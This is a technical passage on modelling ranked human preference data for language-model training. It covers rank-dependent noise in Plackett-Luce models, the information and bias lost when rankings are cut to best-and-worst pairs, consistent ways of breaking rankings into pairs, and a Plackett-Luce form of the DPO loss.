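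*Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* (Bradley and Daly, 1992) gives the most detailed figures, from rankings by about 300 Stockholm bus commuters. In each of three experiments, the commuters arranged nine cards, each describing a bus service, along a metre stick between the best and worst possible services. The scale factors, relative to the first choice, were as follows.

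| Choice | Service levels | Bus stops | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3rd | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4th | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 6th | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7th | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 8th | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

At a scale of 0.24, an option twice as strong as its rival wins 54 percent of the time instead of 67 percent. In the first experiment, the seven scale factors raised the log-likelihood by 88, which gives a test statistic of twice that, 176. If the scales were equal, the statistic would exceed 14 only 5 percent of the time.

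The criteria also changed from rank to rank, as giving each rank its own weights significantly improved the fit again. Even the scale factors alone altered the balance between features. Adding them raised the weight of having to change buses from about 0.6 times that of a 20 percent fare rise to slightly more than that of the fare rise.

Bradley and Daly also checked whether their method could have created the pattern. They simulated rankings with the same noise at every place, and none of the estimated scale factors differed significantly from 1. They concluded that real people decide differently at different points in a ranking.

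### Careless raters or the wrong formula

In that simulation, Bradley and Daly drew the noise only from a Gumbel distribution, the one for which Plackett-Luce is exact. When Yan and Yoo tried other distributions, perfectly consistent simulated rankers produced falling scale factors too.

Their simplest example has three options and noise spread evenly over a fixed range. Of every 96 rankers, 64 put option 1 first, 25 put option 2 first and 7 put option 3 first. From these first choices, Plackett-Luce predicts that option 2 will beat option 3 in 25 cases out of 32, or 78 percent. But of the 64 rankers who put option 1 first, only 44, or 69 percent, put option 2 second. Fitting that lower figure takes a scale factor of about 0.62, although every ranker ordered the options exactly by the utility they felt. Knowing which option came first gives no information about the order of the others when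 the noise is Gumbel, but it does with other kinds of noise, and the formula then makes the difference look like carelessness.

In a larger simulation with five options, 500 rankers and normally distributed noise, the average scale factors were 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63. The test for equal stages should reject consistent rankers in 5 percent of samples, but it rejected them in about 95 percent. The bus commuters' factors fell much further, to around 0.2, so carelessness probably accounts for part of that decline. The simulations can't show how large that part is, because the commuters ranked nine options rather than five, and Yan and Yoo found that the distortion grows when preferences are weak compared with the noise.

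Shorter lists can help separate the two explanations. Developers could show some raters only C and D, then compare how often C wins with how often it ranks above D across all lists of four, whichever response came first. If raters order responses by the utility they feel, the two rates should match, whatever the shape of the noise. If raters stop paying attention after choosing the best, C should rank above D less often in the lists of four. A difference could also mean that seeing A and B changes what people think of C and D, but either way it would be a reason to distrust the lower ranks.

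Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) provide a suitable test in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*. It checks whether two sets of pairwise comparisons share the same winning probabilities, and it makes essentially no assumptions about the noise. However, it needs more than one comparison of each pair from each source, and it treats comparisons as independent, so each ranking should contribute only one pair. They applied the test to real data and found that direct comparisons and comparisons derived from numerical scores had different distributions.

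A failure of Plackett-Luce would also show in which response comes second. If A, B, C and D have strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, B should rank above C two-thirds of the time, whether A or D came first. If B usually ranks above C when A is first but rarely does when D is first, the formula is wrong, and a likely reason is that A and B are near-copies that appeal to the same people. A scale factor can't fix this, because it changes how random the second choice is without making it depend on the first.

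Repeated pairwise judgments allow another check. Under Bradley-Terry, if A usually beats B, A beats any third response at least as often as B does. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats D 90 percent of the time, but A beats D only 70 percent of the time. No set of rewards gives those three win probabilities, though observed win rates like these could arise by chance when there are few comparisons.

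### When the worst is as clear as the best

Later work on lists of four found the noise somewhere else. In *Testing the stability of utility parameters*, Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues (2017) had 822 Warsaw students rank holidays. In some sessions the students picked the best option, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. In others they picked the best, then the worst, then the better of the middle two.

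| Order of choices | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, best, best | 1 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Best, worst, best | 1 | 1.02 | 0.56 |

The worst holiday was as clear a choice as the best, and most of the noise was in the order of the middle two. A scale of 0.56 would reduce B's chance of ranking above C from 0.67 to 0.60.

Scarpa, Notaro and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring scale effects of best/worst rank ordered choice data*, had used best-worst rankings to value the upkeep of alpine grazing commons. They found a similar pattern of scale factors, which they attributed to the format making the task easier. Giergiczny and colleagues tested that explanation by recoding their own data, analysing the rankings from the best-best-best sessions as if the students had alternated between best and worst. The factors came out at 1.00 and 0.57, almost the same as in the sessions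 where students had alternated. The recoding also worked in the other direction. The pattern therefore came from how the analyst split the ranking into choices, and the way of asking made little difference.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those from the bus commuters. With nine options, the bottom few may all be bad in similar ways, while a list of four has only one clearly worst option. Most training lists are also closer in length to four than to nine.

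The weights in this study differed between stages even after the scale correction. In a separate survey about public transport routes, average delay mattered more when people chose the best route, and crowding mattered more when they chose the worst. Giergiczny and colleagues therefore warn against pooling the stages to predict first choices, but they add that this matters less when the aim is to learn people's preferences as a whole. Preference training arguably has that broader aim. A language model has to avoid bad responses as well as produce good ones, so the reasons people put a response last are worth learning.

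### Fitting the scale factors and shortening the ranking

In these surveys, a handful of weights determined each option's reward. In preference training a neural network computes it, but the same test works if the rewards are held fixed. For lists of four, the steps would be:

1. Train a reward model on first choices from part of the data, then freeze it.
2. On the remaining lists, fit Plackett-Luce with one scale factor for all three stages, and again with a separate factor for each.
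3. Double the difference in log-likelihood. With two extra parameters, a result above 5.99 is unlikely if the stages are equally noisy.
4. Divide the later factors by the first, which corrects for a reward model that is generally too confident or too cautious.

With 100,000 lists, the test will detect differences too small to matter, so the size of the factors is more informative than whether the differences are statistically significant. The calculation also treats lists as independent, which exaggerates the evidence when each rater has judged hundreds of them. Resampling by rater gives more accurate margins of error. A low factor shows only that the rewards explain a choice poorly. The reward model may be poor at telling mediocre responses apart, so it's worth checking repeated judgments before blaming the raters.

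The best remedy is usually to keep the scale factor in the loss, multiplying the rewards at each stage by the fitted μ. In DPO, this amounts to using a smaller β for the later choices. Giving the noisy stages less weight in the total loss is a weaker correction. If B comes second only 45 percent of the time because raters were careless, training with the unscaled formula will still move the rewards of B, C and D closer together to match that figure, and a lower weight only weakens this effect.

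A judgment at scale μ carries roughly μ² times as much information about the reward gap as one at full scale. Matching one full-scale judgment takes about four judgments at a scale of 0.5 and about seventeen at 0.24. Even judgments at 0.24 add some information if the loss includes the right factor, but they may not be worth a rater's time.

If the training code can't include scale factors, the alternative is to truncate the ranking. Bradley and Daly advise using no more than the first three or four places of a long ranking and checking how the results change as each place is added. Cutting from the bottom of a list of four could be a mistake, because it would discard the judgment that D is worst. If the pattern from the holiday study holds, it is better to drop only the order of B and C. The probability of "A first, D last" is then the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that fit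 it, ABCD and ACBD.

### Repeating lists and allowing ties

Developers can measure how stable each place in a ranking is by having the same raters judge some lists twice and having other raters judge them too. They can then report how often the same response came first both times, how often the same one came second, and so on.

These percentages need a benchmark, because agreement varies by place in the ranking even when the choices are equally careful. If four responses have strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1 and the noise is drawn independently each time, the Plackett-Luce model implies the following agreement rates.

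| Place | Equal scale at every stage | Scale halved after the first choice | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38% | 38% | 25% |
| Second | 29% | 26% | 25% |
| Third | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Last | 45% | 34% | 25% |

Agreement is lowest in the middle places even when the rater takes equal care throughout, because a response there can move up or down. This may explain part of the instability that Liang and colleagues found in the middle of people's rankings. In this example, the last place is the best one to check, because the halved scale lowers its agreement by 11 points. With 200 repeated lists, each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points.

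Raters should also be able to declare ties. A rater who can't separate B and C but has to rank them will produce an arbitrary order that looks like a preference. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994) treats a tie as an incomplete ranking, so the likelihood sums the probabilities of every order the tie allows. Stata's *cmrologit* command can approximate this sum with Efron's method. When a rater means that two responses are equally good, this approach loses that information, because it records a missing judgment instead of a small gap. Counting ties at each position in the ranking also shows where raters struggle.

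Raters also get tired over a session. Bradley and Daly studied 234 people who each compared about 13 pairs of train services. The scale factor fell to about 0.74 of its second-comparison value by the fifth comparison and 0.37 by the twelfth. Fatigue, unlike rank position, left the balance between price, time and comfort almost unchanged. Giving each rater the lists in a different random order therefore prevents most of the harm, though it can't recover the lost precision.

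### Noise or disagreement

Suppose raters rank response B above response C in exactly half of all rankings. They may be unable to tell the two apart, or B may be short and C thorough, with half of the raters reliably preferring short answers and the other half thorough ones. The pooled rankings look the same in both cases, so a reward model trained on them will give B and C equal rewards, even though every rater in the second case prefers one to the other.

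Comparing how often raters agree with themselves and with each other distinguishes random judgments from real disagreement. Let p be a rater's chance of putting B above C. If p is 0.5 for everyone, two judgments agree half the time, whoever makes them. If p is 0.9 for half of the raters and 0.1 for the others, a rater agrees with their own earlier judgment 82 percent of the time but with another randomly chosen rater only 50 percent of the time. In general, the difference between the two rates is twice the variance of p across raters, so it measures real disagreement on that pair. Raters who remember their first answers will inflate this difference, so the two sessions should be several days apart.

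Averages can't reveal such a split. In each of two random halves of a large group, B would come out ahead about half the time, so split-half reliability can be high even when people disagree deeply. Giergiczny and colleagues found that the holidays in first, second, third and last place matched between their two ways of asking in 93.8, 92.6, 92.5 and 93.9 percent of cases, respectively. The same caution applies here, because they compared totals across many students, and those totals can stay stable while individual students change their minds.

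Developers who know something about their raters can also compare groups. Rastogi and colleagues extended their test to rankings and found that preferences for types of sushi differed by age, gender and region. When groups have different tastes, Plackett-Luce can fail on their combined rankings even if it fits each group perfectly. For instance, raters who put a short answer first mostly like short answers, so their second choices won't follow the strengths estimated from everyone.

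Discarding lists on which raters disagree, as HelpSteer3-Preference did when scores were too far apart, removes both careless judgments and real differences of opinion. Having some raters judge a sample of those lists again would show whether the discarded disagreements were mostly careless or mostly real.

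## What is lost when a ranking is cut to its best and worst

Suppose a rater ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and training keeps only "A over D". The model learns from fewer judgments, so the rewards it learns are less precise. They can also be biased, however many rankings the developers collect, because A and D were selected for coming first and last. Statisticians study both problems under the name rank-breaking, which means splitting a ranking into pairs and treating the pairs as independent comparisons.

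### How much information a ranking holds

Keeping only the best and worst responses leaves 1 of the 6 pairs in a ranking of four responses, and 1 of the 36 in a ranking of nine. These counts overstate how much information the full ranking holds, because some pairs follow from others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C.

Fisher information is a better measure. It describes how sharply the probability of an observation responds to the parameters, and more of it allows a smaller error in the estimates. Suppose all the responses are equally strong and m of them remain to be ranked, so the rater picks each with probability 1/m. If the picked response's reward rises slightly, the log-probability of that pick rises at a rate of 1 − 1/m. For each of the other m − 1 responses the rate is −1/m. Squaring the rates and adding them up gives

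(1 − 1/m)² + (m − 1)/m² = 1 − 1/m.

A ranking of K responses passes through m = K, then K − 1, and so on down to 2, so its total information is

K − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K).

For K = 2 this is 1/2, the value of a single comparison. For K = 4 it is 1.92, so a ranking of four responses is worth about 3.8 independent comparisons, even though it contains 6 pairs. Choosing the best response accounts for 1.5 of the 3.8, choosing the next best for 1.33, and choosing between the last two for 1. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs and is worth about 12.3 independent comparisons.

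*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) has the same expression in a lower bound on error. The worst-case squared error of any unbiased estimator is at least a constant times a term that depends on how well the lists link the items. For lists of K items, the constant is 1 divided by 1 − (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K)/K. If raters read the same number of items in total, the constant is 4 for pairs, 2.1 for lists of four and 1.5 for lists of nine, and it approaches 1 as the lists get longer. In simulations with 1,024 items, cutting long rankings down to separate pairs raised the error about fourfold when the items were equally strong, and about sixfold when their rewards ranged from −2 to 2.

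Ranking uses a rater's reading time efficiently. A rater who ranks four responses together provides nearly twice as much information as one who compares them as two separate pairs.

The same method gives the value of each way of cutting a ranking. As before, this assumes the responses are equally strong, and the unit is one independent comparison.

| What the training data keeps | Pairs, K = 4 | Information, K = 4 | Pairs, K = 9 | Information, K = 9 |
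|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 6 | 3.8 | 36 | 12.3 |
| All its pairs, treated as independent | 6 | 3.6 | 36 | 10.8 |
| Best and worst | 5 | 3.6 | 15 | 8.5 |
| Extreme pair, with the right formula | 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Best only | 3 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.8 |
| One pair picked at random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When four responses are nearly equal in strength, the pair made of the best and worst holds as much information as 3.4 ordinary comparisons, because coming first while another response comes last is much stronger evidence than winning a single comparison. The log-odds of "A first, D last" against "D first, A last" are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, times the reward gap. Information grows with the square of that factor, and 1.83 squared is 3.4. For nine responses, the sum runs up to 1/8 and the factor is 2.72.

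The figure of 3.4 may not hold in practice, because it depends on the training loss and the noise model. It requires a loss that accounts for how the pair was selected, which the ordinary pairwise loss does not do. It also assumes the Gumbel noise behind the Plackett-Luce model, which has a short left tail, so a good response rarely comes last by accident. As a result, naming only the worst of four responses is worth 3.1 comparisons, while naming only the best is worth 1.5. With symmetric noise, the two would be worth the same.

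A best-and-worst answer also keeps less of the ranking's total information when the responses differ in strength. It keeps 93 percent at equal strengths, but about 86 percent at strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If A always comes first and D always comes last, the best-and-worst answer is the same every time and gives no information about how B compares with C. A full ranking would still compare those two.

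### A wide gap produces a small gradient

An extreme pair also contributes less to the gradient of the pairwise loss once the model has learned the rough order. The loss weights each pair's gradient by the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. For responses with strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the weights are as follows.

| Pair | Weight |
|---|---|
| A over D | 0.11 |
| A over C, B over D | 0.20 each |
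| A over B, B over C, C over D | 0.33 each |

Training on A over B therefore pushes the two rewards apart three times as hard as training on A over D. The extreme pair, A over D, has about 7 percent of the total weight on all six pairs.

A small gradient isn't a fault in itself, because the model already predicts that A beats D and has little left to learn from that pair. At the start of DPO training, every implicit reward is zero, so all six pairs, including the extreme one, have a weight of 0.5. If the model wrongly ranked D above A, A over D could have the largest weight. The small weight matters when training continues long after the model has learned to avoid the worst responses, because the data contains few close pairs to correct it. Close pairs are also the ones that raters most often get wrong, and a wrong label pushes the rewards in the wrong direction with a large weight.

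### Why the extreme pair is biased

The pair "A over D" exists only because A came first and D last, but the pairwise loss treats it as if someone had chosen those two responses beforehand and asked a rater which was better. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) prove in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* that this makes the estimates inconsistent, meaning that they don't converge to the true values as the data grow, even if the model of the rater is right. Their result covers every random-utility model in which the noise has a fixed shape and can take any value, so it applies to normal noise as well as Gumbel noise.

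A list of three shows how the bias arises. Suppose many raters rank B, C and D, whose true strengths are 4, 2 and 1. In a direct comparison, B would beat D with odds of 4 to 1. Keeping only the best and worst gives "B over D" when the ranking is B, C, D, which has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. It gives "D over B" when the ranking is D, C, B, which has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 1/21. The odds in the training data are therefore 8 to 1, and a model that fits them will exaggerate the gap between B and D.

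The exaggeration comes from the middle response. To reverse the usual outcome, D has to come first, and then C has to beat B as well. In general, the odds of B over D among extreme pairs are

s(B)/s(D) × (s(B) + s(C)) / (s(C) + s(D)).

The first fraction is the true odds. The second is greater than 1 whenever B is stronger than D, so the extreme pairs always overstate the odds in favour of the better response. The size of the second fraction, and therefore the learned gap between B and D, depends on C, which the recipe discards. If C is very weak, the inferred odds approach 16 to 1, the square of the true odds. If C is very strong, they approach the true odds of 4 to 1.

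The bias is larger for longer lists. This table gives the odds that would appear in the training data if many raters ranked A, B, C and D, whose true strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1.

| Pair | True odds | Odds among extreme pairs | Reward gap multiplied by | Odds among the five best-and-worst pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.04 |
| B over C | 2 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| C over D | 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
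| A over C | 4 | 19.1 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| B over D | 4 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| A over D | 8 | 46.5 | 1.8 | 9.5 |

The true rewards are evenly spaced, but a model trained on extreme pairs would estimate a much larger gap between A and B than between C and D. The five pairs from a best-and-worst answer are also biased, but far less. Adding the pairs that involve B and C therefore removes most of the distortion, even without a ranking of B against C.

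Exaggerated odds make DPO move the language model further from the reference model than it should. With β = 0.5, the trained model's odds of generating A over D would be about 2,200 times the reference model's, instead of 64 times.

The order within a list survives, but comparisons across lists can be wrong. Suppose two lists of three for the same prompt share a response Z with a strength of 1. One list also contains X, with a strength of 3, and a very weak response. The other contains Y, with a strength of 5, and a very strong response. The extreme pairs imply odds of nearly 9 to 1 for X over Z but only about 5 to 1 for Y over Z. A model that fits both odds will prefer X to Y, although Y is better. Most preference datasets have one list per prompt, so no response links two lists directly, but features shared by responses to different prompts could link lists indirectly.

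Checking how well the model fits may not reveal the problem. For a single list of three responses, a Bradley-Terry model fits the odds among best-worst pairs perfectly, but with the wrong strengths. Each response's fitted strength equals its true strength divided by the combined true strength of the other two.

### When rescaling is enough

The bias would be much less serious if it multiplied every reward gap by the same number. That is what happens under MaxDiff, the best-worst model in which a rater is most likely to name the two responses with the widest gap. Its odds for "A best, D worst" against "D best, A worst" are

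(s(A)/s(D)) / (s(D)/s(A)) = (s(A)/s(D))².

The log-odds are exactly double the true reward gap, whatever other responses are in the list. Halving the learned rewards corrects the error, and in DPO doubling β has the same effect. Developers who tune β by experiment would correct for this factor of two without noticing it.

Under Plackett-Luce, the multiplier varies between pairs, from 1.3 to 2.4 in the table above, so tuning β can correct the average but not the spacing of the strengths. When preferences are weak, so that all the strengths are close together, the multiplier is nearly the same for every pair (1.83 for lists of four), and tuning β works almost as well as it does under MaxDiff. But the multiplier also depends on the length of the list. Even with weak preferences, a dataset that mixes lists of three, four and nine has multipliers of 1.5, 1.83 and 2.72, and no single β fits them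 all.

Developers can also correct the loss. A model trained on the probability of "A first, D last", summed over both orders of B and C, would converge to the right strengths if Plackett-Luce holds. This takes no further judgments from raters, but the model has to compute rewards for B and C, so developers need to have kept the text of the middle responses.

### Which reductions are safe

One can check whether a way of cutting rankings is biased by looking at the odds it produces. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) prove that a way of cutting rankings is consistent under Plackett-Luce exactly when, among the comparisons it keeps, the odds of i over j equal s(i)/s(j) for every pair. The main options give the following odds for B, C and D, where the correct odds of B over D are 4 to 1.

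| Positions compared in each ranking | Odds of B over D |
|---|---|
| First with last | 8 |
| First with second | 2 |
| Second with last | 4 |
| First with each of the others | 4 |
| Last with each of the others | 5.8 |
| Each response with its neighbour | 2.75 |
| All three pairs | 4 |

Comparing the first-ranked response with each of the others gives the right odds. The data then contains "B over D" exactly when B comes first and "D over B" exactly when D does, and each response's chance of coming first is proportional to its strength. Comparing first only with last biases the odds in one direction, and comparing first only with second biases them in the other. These errors cancel when the first response is compared with all the others.

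The same argument applies further down. Once the first response is out, the remaining ones form a new Plackett-Luce list, and the second response compared with everything below it also gives the right odds. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia prove that nothing else works. Under Plackett-Luce, a reduction is consistent only if it is built from complete blocks, each consisting of one position compared with every position below it. For a list of four the blocks are

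- first with second, third and last
- second with third and last
- third with last.

Of the 63 possible sets of position pairs, only the seven that combine these blocks are consistent. The five pairs from a best-and-worst answer are inconsistent because they include second with last but leave out second with third. Comparing only neighbours is also inconsistent unless all the strengths are equal. In the 2013 simulations, estimates from neighbours were less accurate than estimates from all pairs.

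Another safe method is to choose the pairs without looking at the ranking. Any subset of a Plackett-Luce list follows Plackett-Luce with the same strengths, a property that Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, call internal consistency. A developer can therefore split the responses into random pairs, then use the ranking to see which response in each pair placed higher. Hajek and colleagues show that pairs with no response in common are also independent. A list of four gives two such pairs, so this method keeps about half of the information, which was equivalent to 3.8 comparisons, and introduces no bias. Pairing the top response with one of the others at random is also consistent, but it yields only one comparison's worth of information.

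### The one safe pair of positions

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia show that if a recipe keeps only one pair of positions from every ranking, at most one choice of pair is safe. For some noise distributions it is the first two places, for others it is the last two, and for others no pair is safe.

Their characterization of consistent reductions implies that the last two places are the safe pair under Plackett-Luce, because third with last is the only block that consists of a single pair. A later example in the paper instead gives Plackett-Luce as a case where the first two places are safe. The table above confirms that the last two are safe, since comparing first with second gives odds of 2 to 1 and comparing second with last gives the correct 4 to 1. The labels in the example are therefore probably the wrong way round. The first two places are safe for the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution,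 which describes a rater who picks the worst response first and works upwards. The paper also conjectures that the last two places are safe when the noise has its longer tail on the right, as Gumbel noise does, which agrees with the calculation.

This is an awkward way to choose training pairs. In the example list, the safe pair is C over D, and a model trained on such pairs would seldom see the best response to a prompt. Raters may also rank the lower places less carefully. The result is more useful as a warning that neither the extreme pair nor the top two is a neutral sample of a rater's preferences.

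The warning is stronger if the noise isn't Gumbel. When the noise is symmetric, as normal noise is, using all the pairs is the only consistent reduction. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia simulated rankings of five items with normal noise and compared using all pairs with a reduction based on the top three places, which would be consistent under Plackett-Luce. With 200 rankings, using all pairs gave a rank correlation with the true order that was 0.29 higher.

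Using all pairs is the most robust choice because whether B ranks above D depends only on the utilities the rater felt for those two, whatever the shape of the noise. With normal noise, the logistic formula would still be slightly wrong, but there would be no selection bias in the data. This robustness assumes that raters take equal care at every place in the ranking.

### Two results on all pairs that seem to conflict

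Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues prove that using all the pairs from full rankings is consistent. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, say that using all the pairs in the data is inconsistent, but they are discussing partial orders, in which some items have no recorded order between them, so both claims are right.

They explain this using what they call separators, which are items whose relation to every other item in the list is known and which have at least one item below them. In a full ranking, every item except the last is a separator. Comparing each separator with everything below it therefore gives all the pairs, and none of them causes bias. In a partial order, some items aren't separators, and the comparisons those items win cause bias.

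A best-and-worst answer on four responses is a partial order that puts A above B and C, and B and C above D. Only A is a separator, because D has a known relation to every other response but none below it. The safe comparisons are therefore A over B, A over C and A over D, the same three that naming only the best response would give. Choosing D as the worst adds two pairs, B over D and C over D, but including them biases the result by raising the implied odds of A over D from 8 to about 9.5. Avoiding that bias while still using the choice of D requires training the model on the probability of the whole answer instead of on pairs. According to the table of information values, the answer is then worth 3.6 comparisons instead of 1.5.

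Khetan and Oh also tested the effect in simulations with 1,024 items, where each rater ordered a random set of 128 and revealed only which items stood at eight fixed positions. The error of the consistent method shrank in proportion to the number of raters, while a naive choice of pairs gave inconsistent estimates. Estimates for weak items were much worse when the eight positions were all near the top than when the positions were spread through the list, because weak items rarely reach the top. This is an argument for recording some of the lower places in preference training, since a model also has to learn which responses are bad.

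The analysis assumes that the form of the answer is fixed in advance. The proof therefore doesn't cover a recipe that keeps a pair only when the scores are far enough apart, because what is kept then depends on the answer.

### The price of treating pairs as independent

Fitting all the pairs from a ranking gives consistent estimates even though the pairs aren't independent. Han and Xu explain that a response's number of wins in a full ranking depends only on its place, so fitting all the pairs means choosing rewards so that each response's expected rank matches its observed average rank. Dependence between the pairs doesn't change the expected ranks, and the true strengths satisfy this condition in expectation.

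Because the pairs in a ranking are dependent, treating them as independent loses some precision. For equally strong responses, it reduces the value of a ranking from 3.8 comparisons to 3.6 for lists of four, and from 12.3 to 10.8 for lists of nine. Developers would need about 6 percent more lists of four, or 14 percent more lists of nine, to make up for the loss. Khetan and Oh recover some of it by weighting each pair by one over the number of responses ranked below the pair's winner. In a list of four, the three pairs won by the top response get a weight of 1/3 each, the two won by the second response get 1/2 each, and the one won by the third gets 1. This raises the value from 3.60 to 3.72. In their simulations with lists of 128, the weighted pairs were as accurate as maximum likelihood on the rankings themselves.

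Software that counts each pair in a ranking as a separate observation will report standard errors, and therefore margins of error, that are too small by a factor of about 1.3 for lists of four and 1.8 for lists of nine.

### One ranking per prompt

Most of this theory assumes that many people rank the same items. A preference dataset usually has only one ranking per prompt, so it doesn't show the odds of A over D for any particular prompt. If the model had to fit only that one comparison, the loss would keep falling however large the gap between A and D became. The model learns sensible gaps only because the same parameters are also fitted to thousands of other prompts.

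Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this situation in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Each sample is a new prompt with K responses and one ranking. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, with the same weights for every prompt, as if developers trained only the last layer of a reward model. They compare maximum likelihood on whole rankings with the InstructGPT method of splitting each ranking into all its pairs. Both methods converge to the true weights, but using whole rankings gives lower variance when there is a lot of data. For weak preferences, the difference is the one calculated above, 3.8 against 3.6 for lists of four, whatever the features are.

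For smaller samples the theory is less clear. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for whole rankings gets worse as lists get longer, while their bound for pairs doesn't, but they think this comes from a loose proof. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the advantage of whole rankings. It describes work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which longer rankings improve efficiency in theory, provided the analysis uses suitably informative observations, but splitting the same rankings into pairs gave better results in practice.

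Neural networks can learn features as well as weights, so no theorem guarantees that they recover the true reward, and the bias from extreme pairs remains. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training aims at the odds among the recorded pairs, even if its assumptions are false. If some reward function reproduces those odds, training recovers them. Otherwise it finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. In a dataset of extreme pairs, the recorded odds are inflated, so a larger network or more data would bring the model closer to 46.5 to 1 rather than 8 to 1.

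Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the result about the closest fit with small networks and artificial data. They trained on comparisons that followed a Bradley-Terry model and on others altered so that no reward function could match them. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 on the Bradley-Terry data and 0.066 on the altered data. Most of the error on the altered data would remain even with more data.

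The analysis by Pukdee and colleagues also shows that leaving out the middle responses matters for reasons other than bias. Accuracy depends on the margin, which is the size of the reward gaps, and on connectivity, which is how well the recorded comparisons determine the differences that matter at test time. Extreme pairs have wide margins, but within a list they connect only A and D, so the model has to infer the rewards of B and C from other prompts. To see whether connectivity matters with real data, the researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset.

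| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the narrowest margins but beat two datasets with wider ones, which supports the idea that margins alone aren't enough. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only four datasets and they also differ in subject matter. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of dropping the middle of a list.

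How much the bias matters depends on how the rewards are used. If a reward model only has to pick the best of several responses to a prompt, inflated gaps do no harm as long as the order is right. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and DPO both use the size of the gaps, so the distortion affects how far the language model moves and which differences it emphasizes. Training for only a few passes over the data limits the effect, because training may end long before the gaps reach their inflated values.

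When an AI judge's ranking never varies, the true odds are infinite, so there is no correct finite gap for the extreme pair to inflate. The learned gaps then depend on the network, the regularization and when training stops. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* cites a result by Xu and Kankanhalli that when preferences are nearly certain, small changes in some of them can cause disproportionate changes in what Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models predict for other comparisons, although Plackett-Luce is less sensitive. Cutting a fixed judge's ranking to its best and worst therefore mostly discards information, namely B and C and everything the judge's scores showed about them.

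## Training on rankings with choice-model likelihoods

Developers who keep the whole ranking need a loss that can use it. They can choose a statistical model of how raters rank responses, then train the language model to maximize the probability of the recorded rankings under that model. Choosing the Plackett-Luce model gives a version of DPO that works for rankings of any length.

### Plackett-Luce DPO

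The DPO derivation gives response i a reward of β log(p(i)/q(i)) + β log Z, where p and q are its probabilities under the language model and the reference model. Its strength, e raised to that reward, is therefore

s(i) = Z^β × (p(i)/q(i))^β.

At each stage, the Plackett-Luce model divides one strength by a sum of strengths from the same list. All the responses answer the same prompt, so the factor Z^β appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. Write u(i) for what remains, (p(i)/q(i))^β. The loss for the ranking A, B, C, D is then

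−log [u(A) / (u(A) + u(B) + u(C) + u(D))] − log [u(B) / (u(B) + u(C) + u(D))] − log [u(C) / (u(C) + u(D))].

Suppose β is 0.5 and the language model assigns A, B, C and D respectively 64, 16, 4 and 1 times the probability that the reference model does. These ratios give strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the three terms are 0.63, 0.56 and 0.41, for a total loss of 1.59. At the start of training, all 24 orders are equally likely and the loss is log 24, or 3.18.

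Dropping Z doesn't limit which rewards the model can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function differs from the implicit reward of some language model only by a constant for each prompt. This constant doesn't affect the predicted rankings or the optimal language model.

For a top-k ranking, the loss keeps only the first k terms, and for a single-best judgment it keeps only the first term. Lists can differ in length from prompt to prompt. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, uses the single-best version to compare one good response with several bad ones.

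### How the middle responses change the gradient

The gradient of this loss shows how strongly each ranking affects each reward. For one response, it is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities of picking that response at every stage where it is still available, minus 1 if the rater picked it at one of those stages. For B this gives 4/15 + 4/7 − 1, or −0.162. D is never picked ahead of another response, so its gradient is 1/15 + 1/7 + 1/3, or 0.543. Training moves rewards against the gradient, so a negative gradient raises the reward.

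| Response | Extreme pair | Best only | Top 2 | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.111 | −0.467 | −0.467 | −0.467 |
| B | 0 | +0.267 | −0.162 | −0.162 |
| C | 0 | +0.133 | +0.419 | +0.086 |
| D | +0.111 | +0.067 | +0.210 | +0.543 |

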